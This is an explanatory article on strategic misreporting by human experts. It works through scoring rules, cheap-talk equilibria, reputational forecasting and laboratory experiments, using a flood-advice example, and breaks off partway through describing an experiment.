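# Strategic misreporting by experts when decisions depend on their stated credences

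## Why would an expert state a probability they do not believe?

An expert misreports strategically when they state a probability they do not believe because of the effect the statement will have. This can happen wherever one person understands a risk and another has to act on it, as when a hydrologist advises a town council or an economist advises a company board. Weather forecasters were writing about the problem by 1950. Statisticians have since designed payments under which an expert who cares only about money expects to earn the most by reporting honestly, and economists have studied what happens when the expert also cares about something else.

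An expert's credence is the probability they actually assign to a claim, and their report is the probability they state. In *What is a good forecast?*, an essay on weather forecasting, Murphy (1993) called the match between a forecaster's judgment and the forecast they give out "consistency", and distinguished it from the forecast's accuracy and its value to users. Strategic misreporting is a failure of consistency, and it can occur even when the expert's judgment is excellent.

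### A flood, two thresholds and a false 6%

Suppose protecting a town against a flood costs 1 and averts a loss of 20. Protection is worth buying when 20 times the probability of the flood exceeds 1, so when the probability is above 5%. The decision-maker's rule is then "act if the reported risk exceeds 5%". A decision rule is a mapping from reported probabilities to an action. Users of weather forecasts can reason the same way. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson work through a case where precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act when the probability is above 10%.

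The town's adviser has a credence of 3%. The expected loss on the decision-maker's figures is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, so spending 1 to avoid it would be a waste. But the adviser counts the loss as 40, perhaps giving weight to people downstream whom the council leaves out. This makes the expected loss 1.2, and protection is worth buying at any probability above 2.5%. The town will do nothing if the adviser reports 3%, but it will build the defences if the adviser reports 6%.

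The adviser and the decision-maker may agree about how likely a flood is but disagree about how much it would matter. The adviser gets the decision they want by misstating the probability instead of arguing about that disagreement. Economists would call this a preference gap, meaning that the two would want different actions given the same information. The gap matters only for credences between 2.5% and 5%. At 1% neither wants protection and at 10% both do, so the adviser loses nothing by telling the truth.

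A cruder stake in the decision has the same effect. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain passes some threshold, and will otherwise rent a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

### Why paying for accuracy does not fix it

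Paying advisers according to how their forecasts turn out can increase misreporting rather than reduce it if the payment formula is a bad one. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather.

A penalty formula that looks reasonable can lead an adviser to misreport. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the flood comes and 0 if it does not. An adviser with credence p who reports q expects a penalty of p(1−q) + (1−p)q, which equals p + q(1−2p). For a credence of 3%, that is 0.03 + 0.94q, which is smallest when q is zero. An adviser who cares only about the penalty will therefore report zero for any risk they believe is below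 50%.

A proper scoring rule is a formula without this defect. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, a rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the forecast they believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Brier's rule squares the distance. The adviser pays (1−q)² if the flood comes and q² if it does not, so the expected penalty is

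p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)².

The term p(1−p) depends only on the credence, and nothing the adviser says can change it. The other term is a square, so it is never negative, and it vanishes only when q = p. Honesty is therefore the unique best report, which is what the rule needs to be strictly proper. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it comes out twice as large and runs from 0 to 2. The argument is the same.)

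Under this rule, an adviser who honestly reports a 3% chance of the flood has an expected penalty of 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. Reporting 6% instead adds (0.06 − 0.03)² = 0.0009. If each unit of penalty costs the adviser £1,000, the lie costs 90 pence on average.

Larger payments help, but they have to be enormous. If getting the defences built is worth just £200 to the adviser personally, a unit of penalty would have to cost about £222,000 to outweigh that. Even this is too little, because the adviser can lower the false report to just over 5%, where it adds only 0.0004 to the expected penalty, and the required figure rises to £500,000. At that rate, an adviser who honestly said 3% would owe about £470,000 if the flood came.

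The penalty grows with the square of the misstatement, so a small misstatement is penalized very little, but the adviser gets the whole benefit as soon as the report crosses 5%. An adviser whose credence is 4.9% needs to shift the number by only a tenth of a percentage point. Boutilier points out that the decision-maker is close to indifferent near the threshold and so loses little by being misled. At 4.9%, the town pays 1 for protection worth 0.98 to it. At 3%, it pays 1 for protection worth 0.6, a much larger loss. Boutilier proposes a payment that also cancels out the adviser's interest in the decision, but to set that payment the decision-maker has to know what the interest is.

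The proof assumed an adviser who cares only about the average payment. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) drops that assumption and shows that, on a yes-or-no question, a risk-averse forecaster shades the report towards 50–50 to even out the possible payments. The paper gives an exact formula for a rule that pays according to the logarithm of the probability placed on what actually happened. The forecaster raises the honest odds to the power 1/(1+αb), where α measures dislike of risk and b is the scale of the payment. With a credence of 3%, the odds against the flood are about 32 to 1. If αb equals 1, the forecaster reports the square root of those odds, which is a probability of about 15%. If αb is only a quarter, the report is still 5.8%, enough to trigger the defences even though the forecaster has no stake in them. In this case a smaller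 b brings the report closer to the truth, but it takes a large b to outweigh a stake in the decision, so reducing one distortion increases the other.

Scoring is still useful. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* argues that strictly proper rules reward expertise as well as honesty, so a decision-maker can use them to pay an expert for looking harder at the evidence. But they are a weak defence against misreporting by an expert who wants something other than a good score.

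### Other motives

An expert who wants a particular decision may overstate or understate the risk. The adviser who counts the flood loss as 40 overstates it. An adviser who counted the loss as 10 would want protection only if the probability of a flood were above 10%, so with a credence of 7% they would be tempted to report 4%.

Experts who want to look accurate usually moderate their reports. In the model in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013), forecasters who want a reputation for being well informed shade their forecasts towards the established consensus, because a forecast far from it is likely to be embarrassing later. Moderating here means moving closer to what people already think, which may itself be alarming. If everybody else says 30%, an expert with a credence of 3% moderates by reporting a higher number.

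Wanting to stand out has the opposite effect, because when only the most accurate forecaster gets attention, a forecaster gains more from being right when few others are. Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, built a model in which a forecaster's wage depends partly on accuracy and partly on publicity, which is shared among everyone who hits the correct figure. In the extreme case where only publicity counts and all forecasters hold identical beliefs, their forecasts spread out in proportion to the probabilities. If a hundred forecasters all agree that growth of 4% has a 3% chance of happening, three of them will predict it, and an observer would see disagreement where there is none. The exaggeration is again away from the crowd, so it may be up or down. Both models concern forecasts of a quantity such as growth, though the same temptations should apply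 to stating a probability. In Marinovic and colleagues' version, which combines the two motives, they cancel out and leave an honest forecast only at one exact balance between them.

Experts may also misstate a probability to please whoever pays or listens to them, shading it towards what those people would like to hear. Laster and colleagues cite the economist Takatoshi Ito, who found in 1990 that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito left open whether the forecasters did this on purpose. Among the stock analysts that Marinovic and colleagues discuss, habitual optimists had better careers than their accuracy alone would explain.

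An audience can influence an expert's stated probabilities much as an employer can. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts by The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, for 42 places. Overall, the stated chances of rain were too high, markedly so in the warm season, and stated chances below 30% were unreliable. The statistician Nate Silver, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, writes that when the channel said 20%, it historically rained about 5% of the time. Silver calls this deliberate and contrasts it with the government's National Weather Service, whose 20% did mean 20%. The likely reason is that viewers resent getting wet unexpectedly more than they resent carrying an umbrella they don't need. But a viewer who sensibly takes precautions when the chance of rain is above 10% would wrongly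 take them on hearing 20%, since the actual chance would be about 5%. The channel also avoids saying 50%, according to Bickel, Floehr and Kim in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, presumably because it sounds like having no forecast at all.

### Error, overconfidence and independent impressions

An expert can honestly report a wrong probability. If the flood adviser believes 3% and reports 3% when better evidence would have supported 10%, the report is mistaken but honest. An adviser who believes 3% but reports 6% is being dishonest, yet may by luck give the more accurate figure. A record of outcomes is therefore evidence about an expert's accuracy, and only indirectly about their honesty.

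Overconfidence is harder to tell apart from strategy. Forecasters who trust their own information too much will sincerely report extreme views, and their published numbers may look just like those of people trying to stand out. Marinovic and colleagues, who fitted their model to forecasts of American economic growth, accept that overconfidence is consistent with their evidence. They also note that underconfidence would produce the same caution as a concern for reputation. The remedies differ, though, because feedback might correct overconfidence but will do little to change a forecaster who misreports deliberately.

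An expert may also give a number that differs from their credence without misleading anyone. Suppose the adviser's own reading of the evidence points to 8%, but most other hydrologists say 2%, and after giving their views due weight the adviser settles on 3%. The 8% is an independent impression, a judgment that sets aside what other experts think. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, calls the underlying state an "inclination", in which the original view still seems right to the expert even though they believe the others are probably correct. The paper argues that inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate. This is plausible, because once all the members have deferred to one another, the group can no longer tell how much separate evidence it had. Reporting the 8% is candid if the adviser labels it, for example by saying "My own reading is 8%, though all things considered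 I would say 3%". Giving the 8% without that label, in order to get the defences built, is strategic misreporting, even though the adviser could defend the figure if challenged.

### Cheap talk and equilibrium

So far the decision-maker has believed whatever the adviser says. A sensible one would ask what the adviser stands to gain. Economists analyse this situation as cheap talk, which is communication that does not directly affect anyone's payoff and that the listener cannot verify. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, stress that such talk may matter a great deal because people act on it. In their example, a company called Rayco has to place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job, and only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If she is happier in the job that suits her ability, she will tell the truth, and Rayco can safely believe her. This is an equilibrium,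 meaning a set of strategies, with matching beliefs, in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy.

Now suppose Sally prefers the demanding job whatever her ability. She would claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Rayco does best to ignore it and, given the payoffs in the example, assign her the undemanding job. If Sally does have high ability, she loses out because she cannot show that she is telling the truth. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture explains that cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything. Informative equilibria can also exist when the two sides' preferences are aligned to some extent. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should.

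In the flood example, honest reports and a trusting decision-maker do not form an equilibrium. If the council believes every report, an adviser with a credence of 3% gains by saying 6%. A council that knows the adviser wants protection above 2.5% should therefore infer from a report of 6% only that the adviser's credence is above 2.5%. An adviser whose credence really is 6% cannot convey this, because an adviser at 3% would copy any statement meant to convey it.

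## How much can an adviser who wants a different decision credibly say?

The council in the flood example can learn only whether its adviser's credence is above 2.5%. But many precautions come in degrees, such as how high to build a flood wall. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser can convey in such cases if the adviser wants somewhat more than the decision-maker does. Most later research on biased advice builds on their model.

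### Why an honest number does not survive

Suppose the council chooses a level of protection between 0 and 1 and wants it to equal the adviser's credence, x. Before hearing any advice, the council regards every value of x from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If it chooses level a, its loss is (a − x)², so being twice as far off is four times as bad. The adviser wants the level to be higher than x by a fixed amount b, so the adviser's loss is (a − x − b)². Both sides know b, but only the adviser knows x. The adviser sends a cheap-talk message, and the council then chooses a.

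If the council took every number at face value, the adviser would add b to each one. If the council subtracted b to correct for this, the adviser would add 2b, and so on. There is no amount of padding at which both would stop adjusting.

Vaguer messages can survive. Take b = 0.05, and suppose the council would respond to one message with a level of 0.50 and to another with 0.52. An adviser who sends the message for 0.50 must want a level below 0.51, so their credence must be below 0.46. The council can work this out, and should then choose something below 0.46 instead of 0.50. The two responses are too close together to form an equilibrium. In this version of the model any two responses have to be at least 2b apart, which leaves room for only a few of them, and each has to serve for a whole range of credences. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form: the adviser in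 effect reports only which interval x lies in. (Their proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired. The theorem itself was right.)

### Three messages at most

The council responds to each message with the midpoint of the interval, because that is the average credence of the advisers who send it. An adviser whose credence falls exactly on a boundary has to be indifferent between the two neighbouring responses, or else advisers just to one side of the boundary would switch messages. This adviser wants the boundary plus b. The midpoint above must therefore be 2b further from the boundary than the midpoint below. Each midpoint is half an interval away, so every interval must be 4b wider than the one beneath it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, the MIT lecture on cheap talk, writes the same condition in terms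 of the boundaries:

next boundary = 2 × (this boundary) − (previous boundary) + 4b.

With b = 0.05, each interval is 0.2 wider than the last. If the lowest has width w, three intervals fill the scale when w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w is about 0.133 and the boundaries are at about 0.133 and 0.467. Four intervals would require 4w + 1.2 = 1, which would make w negative, so at most three messages can be credible.

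| What the adviser conveys | Range of credences | Level the council chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The adviser's highest claims are the vaguest. An adviser sends the same message and gets the same protection whether their credence is 0.5 or 0.99, which is a problem if the adviser is there to warn of disasters. If the adviser wanted less protection than the council, their warnings would be precise and their reassurances vague.

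The number of different messages an adviser can credibly send falls quickly as the preference gap, b, grows. The adviser can send at most seven when b is 0.01 and two when it is 0.1. At 0.25 or above, the adviser can convey nothing.

An adviser with a known bias of 0.05 still removes about four-fifths of the council's loss, reducing it from 1/12, or 0.0833, to 0.0159. The remaining loss is the variance of x within each interval, averaged over the intervals.

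The three-message equilibrium is the best case. The model also has a two-message equilibrium and the uninformative one that cheap talk always has. Economists usually concentrate on the most informative equilibrium, and Wolitzky describes an argument for doing so that Chen, Kartik and Sobel published in 2008. The argument is that an adviser known to want more protection should be believable when admitting that the risk is nil. In the two-message equilibrium, an adviser with a credence of zero gets a level of 0.2 but would much prefer zero, so they have a reason to make that admission. In the three-message equilibrium, the same adviser wants 0.05 and gets 0.067, which they prefer to zero, so they have no reason to make it.

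### What exaggeration costs the adviser

The model doesn't determine which words advisers use. Advisers in the top interval might all say "0.95", and the council would interpret this as "somewhere above 0.467" and choose 0.733. The council would not be deceived, even though 0.95 would misstate nearly all of their credences. Averaged over all credences, the council chooses a level of 0.5, which is also the average it would choose if it knew the adviser's true credence, so the adviser gets no extra protection overall. Exaggeration removes information, so the town gets too much protection when x is 0.5 and too little when x is 0.99.

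The adviser suffers from this as well. Their expected loss is the council's 0.0159 plus b², or 0.0184 in total. If they could bind themselves to tell the truth, and the council knew it, their loss would be b² alone, which is 0.0025. But cheap talk gives them no way of doing so. (The council would also lose only 0.0025 if it handed the decision to the adviser, which is the basic case for delegation.)

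A biased adviser can credibly say more when there are two hazards to compare. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and does not mind which one a customer buys. The seller cannot credibly say that either good is excellent, but can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an adviser who wants as much as possible spent on protection could be believed when saying that floods are a bigger danger than fires. The result is somewhat fragile because it relies on the adviser not caring at all whether the money goes to flood or fire protection.

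### A benevolent expert and many polluters

The models so far have assumed a preference gap. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, derive one from the expert's benevolence, which makes their model troubling for disaster advice. Their main example is climate change. Each of n contributors (countries or individuals) chooses how much to emit. Emitting benefits the contributor, but total emissions harm everybody. The contributors know the benefit but are unsure how severe the harm will be. Before they choose, an expert who knows the severity sends a public message that they cannot verify.

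The expert is a utilitarian: she adds up everyone's welfare. She therefore counts the damage that another tonne of emissions does to all n contributors, while the contributor deciding whether to emit it counts only the damage to himself. If the damage per person is r, she would like each contributor to act as if the damage to himself were n times r.

Suppose there are five contributors, who think r is equally likely to be any value from 1 to 5. Even in the mildest case, where r is 1, the expert wants them to act as though it were 5, the highest value they consider possible. If r is above 1, she wants them to act as though it were even higher than 5. She would therefore send the most alarming message available whatever she knew, and the contributors, knowing this, ignore her. Colo and Pommey prove that communication fails completely whenever the number of contributors is at least the ratio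 of the worst possible damage to the mildest.

Under mild assumptions about the contributors' beliefs, which this example satisfies, they also prove a tighter condition. With n contributors, communication fails if the damage people expect before hearing any advice is no more than n times the mildest damage. Here the expected damage is 3, so three contributors are enough for communication to fail. The expert never wants people to be less worried than they already are and so would never reassure them, which means that a warning gives them no information.

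Colo and Pommey identify three reasons communication fails: there are many contributors, the damage to each is small, and uncertainty about the damage is limited. The second is hard to separate from the third, because multiplying all the damage figures by ten changes neither condition; the result depends on how far the expected damage lies above the mildest case. When contributors differ in how exposed they are, communication is also more likely to fail if nobody bears a large share of the harm. Where some communication survives, adding contributors lowers the highest severity at which the expert can draw a distinction, so the ability to describe the worst cases is again the first to be lost.

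How bad this is for a real warning depends a good deal on who counts as a contributor. If the audience is the general public, n is in the billions, and no plausible range of damage will make the expert's warning credible. If the audience is a couple of hundred governments, and the damage might vary by a factor of a thousand, the simpler condition does not hold, though that alone doesn't guarantee that communication succeeds. Colo and Pommey suggest speaking to small groups of decision-makers, or having countries form coalitions so that fewer parties act independently. They also recommend that experts admit how uncertain the damage is and draw attention to tipping points, since both widen the range of outcomes that the audience takes seriously.

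Colo and Pommey then vary the expert's ethics. Half the contributors are now highly exposed to the damage and half are not. A "Rawlsian" expert (after the philosopher John Rawls) cares only about the more exposed group, and an "anti-Rawlsian" only about the less exposed. If the anti-Rawlsian can communicate at all, so can the utilitarian, and if the utilitarian can, so can the Rawlsian, even though the Rawlsian might seem to have the most reason to sound the alarm. This is because the more exposed contributors respond most to news about the damage, and the Rawlsian's aims are closest to theirs. Colo and Pommey infer that a climate panel that sided with the Global South would be more believable than one that sided with the North. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from a model with two groups and an expert whose ethics everybody knows.

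Credible communication by the expert can also reduce welfare. It does so in one numerical example with four contributors, presumably because news of mild damage leads people to emit more. In another four-contributor example, information would raise welfare, but nobody would believe the expert.

Colo and Pommey believe that climate scientists report what they know, but that audiences discount the reports because the scientists could gain by exaggerating. They concede that reputation and checkable evidence counteract this discounting, and suggest that the model best fits the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the public could not yet see warming for itself. The evidence they cite, such as experiments by Lupia in which people's trust in a speaker depended on perceived common interests and expertise, fits the model, but also fits simpler accounts of trust. Their distinctive prediction is that trust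 falls as the number of contributors rises, other things being equal. They propose testing this by comparing global climate policy with local pollution, but do not carry out the test.

### Laboratory tests

Real advisers' credences and preferences are hard to observe, so economists have tested these ideas mainly in laboratories. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) paired students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer showed one student, the sender, a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The sender sent a message about it to the other student, the receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most when the action matched the number, and the sender earned most when the action exceeded the number by an amount they both knew. No two students were paired more than once, so nobody could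 build a reputation with a partner.

The theory predicts complete honesty when the gap is 0.5, no communication when it is 4, and partial communication in between. A correlation of 1 between the secret number and the message means that the message reveals the number exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that the message is noise.

| Preference gap | Number and message: predicted | Observed | Message and action: predicted | Observed |
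|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |

Communication fell as the gap between senders' and receivers' preferences widened, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. But except at the smallest gap, senders revealed more than they would in equilibrium, and receivers trusted them more than they would in equilibrium. The students showed no clear sign of learning, even over 31 rounds.

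The result that audiences are not fooled on average holds in equilibrium, but these students were not in equilibrium. When the gap was 4, the secret number behind a message of "5" averaged 3.25, so senders were exaggerating substantially, and receivers did not discount enough. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could have expected 71.6 points a round, but the actual receivers averaged 65.8. Senders earned 36.9, against a predicted 29.5.

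Cai and Wang attribute the pattern to differences in sophistication. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. Slightly shrewder senders named the action they wanted, and slightly shrewder receivers subtracted the gap between the sender's preferred action and their own. About three-quarters of the students fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one. Another possible explanation is that people dislike lying, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds to Crawford and Sobel's model. If that is the reason, a real adviser with professional scruples may be more informative than the original model allows.

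Later experiments have supported the basic finding. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication among students in Taiwan, although behaviour came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three possible numbers. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that exaggeration and over-communication both persisted when senders wrote free text instead of a bare number, and that senders benefited from the richer messages more than receivers did. None of these experiments involved professional advisers, who, like the people they advise, have far more practice at this than students do.

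### Adding a second adviser

A decision-maker with a biased adviser can consult a second one. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) studied a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn, with the second hearing the first's advice. If both are biased in the same direction, the second adds nothing, and the decision-maker should consult only the less biased one. This applies, for example, when two advisers both want higher flood defences than the decision-maker does, even if they disagree about how much higher.

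Consulting two experts who are biased in opposite directions is always better than consulting one, if at least one of the two is not an extremist. It can help even when neither would reveal anything if consulted alone. Roughly, an adviser who wants less protection has a reason to contradict an overstatement by an adviser who wants more, and over part of the range this leads them to reveal the exact truth. Two extremists reveal nothing, whether consulted together or separately. With a single exchange the experts always hold something back, but the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can lead them to reveal everything.

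The decision-maker can also ask both advisers at the same time and threaten to respond to disagreement by doing something both would hate. Each then tells the truth because they expect the other to. But the threat is not robust, because if an adviser might be honestly mistaken, disagreement no longer proves that somebody lied. Wolitzky notes that if the biases are large enough and the decision has only one dimension, no fully honest equilibrium survives a small chance of such mistakes.

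Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when a decision has more than one part, two advisers can generally reveal everything, however large their conflict with the decision-maker. Suppose the town must decide on the height of a wall and the size of an evacuation fund. One adviser wants a higher wall than the council does but agrees with it about the fund, and the other wants a bigger fund but agrees about the wall. The council should ask each adviser about the part on which they agree with it. If an adviser's bias affects both parts, the council can ask about some combination of wall and fund that the bias does not affect. The method fails if the advisers' biases are exactly the same or exactly opposed, because there are then no separate questions to ask them.

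Wolitzky also describes a limit to this, which Ambrus and Takahashi identified in 2008. If the wall and the fund compete for one budget, the adviser who wants a higher wall can understate the need for a fund to leave more money for the wall, and honest reporting fails again. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, found that when a decision has only one dimension, equilibria robust to a broad range of beliefs about advisers' mistakes look much like Crawford and Sobel's, in which advisers report intervals and convey only partial information. The best advisers to consult are those with small and opposite biases. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simple version of Battaglini's scheme in the laboratory and confirmed that two senders yielded more information than one, although how much depended on whether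 each sender's interests matched the receiver's on one part of the decision.

All of this requires the advisers to speak separately. Colo and Pommey treat the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, as a single adviser because its members can coordinate what they say. A panel that agrees on one figure before publishing may pool its members' knowledge, but it loses the check that advisers with different aims would have placed on each other.

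## How does wanting to look accurate distort a forecast?

An adviser who doesn't care what the decision-maker does may still have a reason to misreport. Forecasters' pay and careers depend on how well informed they seem, and they can sometimes seem better informed by misstating their views. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, worked out when this happens and how much information is lost. They call this reputational cheap talk, meaning cheap talk by an adviser who wants to be thought well informed.

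### An honest 4 becomes a 3

Suppose a forecaster has to predict next year's economic growth. Public information points to 2%, but the forecaster also has private information, a signal, that points to 6%. The two sources are equally reliable, each with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best estimate weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. The weights here are equal, so the honest forecast is 4%, halfway between the two.

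A year later everyone sees actual growth, and an audience of employers and clients (the "market" in the model) judges the forecaster. The audience already had the public information, so it wants to know how good the forecaster's private information is. To find out, it infers the signal from the forecast. If it believes forecasters are honest, it will take a forecast of f to mean a signal of 2f − 2, so a forecast of 4 reveals the signal of 6. The closer that signal is to actual growth, the better informed the forecaster appears.

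But the forecaster expects growth of 4, so a signal of 6 would look 2 points too high on average. A signal of 4 would make a better impression. The forecaster therefore reports 3, which leads the audience to infer a signal of 4, because 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. More generally, if the honest forecast gives the signal a weight of w, the shaded forecast gives it w². Here the weight falls from a half to a quarter.

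The forecaster knows that 3 is a worse prediction than 4 but reports it anyway to seem better informed. This incentive arises because the audience is sophisticated enough to ask what the forecaster added to common knowledge. If the audience committed to judging forecasters only by the distance between forecast and outcome, 4 would be the best report. The forecaster would also have no reason to distort the forecast if there were no public information or if the signal were perfect, because the best estimate would then be the signal itself.

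### Why the shading cannot last

An audience that expects this shading will take a forecast of 3 to mean a signal of 6. The forecaster still wants to pass for somebody with a signal of 4, and so now has to report 2.5. Once the audience expects that, the forecaster has to report 2.25, and so on towards 2, where the forecast contains only what everybody already knew. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium lets the audience recover the exact signal. Crawford and Sobel reached a similar result for biased advisers by assuming a conflict over the decision, whereas here the conflict comes from the way the audience evaluates forecasters.

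A forecast can still convey some information. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct an equilibrium in which the forecaster reveals only whether the signal was above or below 2. A forecaster with a signal of 6 expects growth above 2%, and so expects "above" to look better in hindsight than "below". The same is true, less strongly, of a forecaster with a signal of 2.1. Neither wants to report the opposite direction, so the forecaster can credibly communicate the signal's direction but not its strength. A forecaster with a signal of 6 would rather be taken for one with a signal of 4, and would use whatever words that forecaster used.

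With these figures, the audience's best estimate of growth is about 3.1% after hearing "above" and 0.9% after hearing "below". Its estimate after "above" is the same whether the honest forecast would have been 4% or 2.05%. The audience is right on average, so the shading towards 2 has disappeared, but hearing only the direction reduces its average squared error by about 64% as much as an honest forecast would have.

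Ottaviani and Sørensen point out the paradox that wanting to be seen as good forecasters makes people forecast poorly. They mention a 1995 report in *The Economist* that a sample of London dustmen had forecast the economy surprisingly well. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that the dustmen had no reputation to worry about.

Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that experts will shade their forecasts towards the public view if they are unsure of their own ability, but will exaggerate if they know it well enough. The reason to exaggerate is that well-informed people hold more extreme views on average, so an extreme forecast suggests good information. Novices would therefore forecast more cautiously than veterans, which researchers can check in field data.

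### When the public already expects an answer

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, also consider yes-or-no questions, where all the information can be lost. For example, the town from earlier should buy flood protection if the probability of a flood is above 5%. Based on public information, the probability is 3%. A hydrologist privately interprets the evidence as either "flood" or "no flood". Hydrologists vary in ability and are right 70% of the time on average, but neither this hydrologist nor the council knows whether this one is better or worse than average.

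Suppose the reading says "flood". By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flood rises to

(0.03 × 0.7) / (0.03 × 0.7 + 0.97 × 0.3) = 6.7%.

A 7% chance of a flood is above the town's threshold, so the council needs to hear about it. But if the hydrologist warns them, there is a 93% chance that no flood will come and the council will conclude that the hydrologist misread the evidence. A hydrologist who cares only about reputation will therefore give the reassuring answer whatever the reading is, and the council will learn nothing from it.

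Reporting a 6.7% chance of a flood instead of predicting one would not solve the problem. The council could infer from the number that the hydrologist's reading was alarming, and would still lower its opinion of the hydrologist if the year stayed dry. So even a perfectly calibrated hydrologist can expect to lose standing by giving a forecast.

Honest reporting is possible in this model only if the probability the public assigns to the more likely answer is no higher than the average accuracy of a reading. At 70% accuracy, the hydrologist could be honest about a flood that the public thought 40% likely, but not about one it thought 3% likely. Even 95% accuracy would not be enough in the second case, because the public is already 97% sure there will be no flood. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on experts to warn of rare disasters. The model is harsh, though, because it allows only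 two readings of fixed reliability. A hydrologist with evidence strong enough to make a flood more likely than not would gain by saying so.

### Following the first speaker

Another expert can create a strong public expectation. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy one another's investments and ignore their own valuable information. In their model, two managers decide in turn. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. Smart managers tend to receive the same signal, while dumb managers receive noise. Disagreement therefore suggests that the managers are dumb, so the second manager does better by copying the first.

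Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required this correlation between smart managers' signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment with the same title, showed that it generally doesn't, because the first manager's choice can shift the public expectation enough to cause herding by itself. Suppose the public thinks a project is 60% likely to succeed, and each expert's independent reading is right 70% of the time. If the first expert honestly says "success", the public's estimate rises to 78%. That is higher than the accuracy of a reading, so the second and third experts will also say "success", whatever their own readings say. Ten experts may agree in public when only the first has revealed any evidence.

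### An experiment with nested balls

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023) tested the yes-or-no model in a laboratory at Bocconi University. Each ball had a coloured shell around a hidden core, and each of these was either blue or orange. The core stood for the truth and the shell for an expert's private information. Each ball was equally likely to come from either of two urns. In the informative urn, every shell matched its core, while in the uninformative urn, the shell's colour gave no information about the core's.

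One participant, the reporter, learned the colour of the shell and sent a report of it to another, the evaluator. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter's pay rose in proportion to this estimate, and the evaluator's pay depended on its accuracy. The reporter therefore gained only by appearing well informed. To keep the task simple, reporters could lie only by calling an orange shell blue. Before seeing the shell, they chose whether to report its colour truthfully or say "blue" regardless.

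The treatments differed in the share of balls with blue cores, which was either 60% or 80% and known to everyone. Across both urns, a shell matched its core 75% of the time. Honest reporting could therefore be an equilibrium when 60% of cores were blue, but not when 80% were. In the main sessions, 94 people each played 64 rounds with changing partners.

Once they had some experience, reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time when 60% of cores were blue and 37% of the time when 80% were. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change, but two other findings fit it less well.

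The first is how much people lied in the 60% treatment, where honesty could have worked. Equilibrium theory allows this, since "always say blue" is also an equilibrium there. But a common model of people with limited strategic foresight predicted honesty, and honesty did slightly better, by 2.4 percentage points of the evaluator's estimate. Cai and Wang's students, by contrast, had revealed more than equilibrium predicted. Meloso and colleagues found that 41% of reporters mostly lied in both treatments, while 30% mostly told the truth in both, even where it cost them money. Another 15% mostly told the truth in the 60% treatment and mostly lied in the 80% treatment, as the model of limited foresight predicted. Equilibrium theory can account for this group and for the habitual liars, but not for the people who stayed honest in the 80% treatment.

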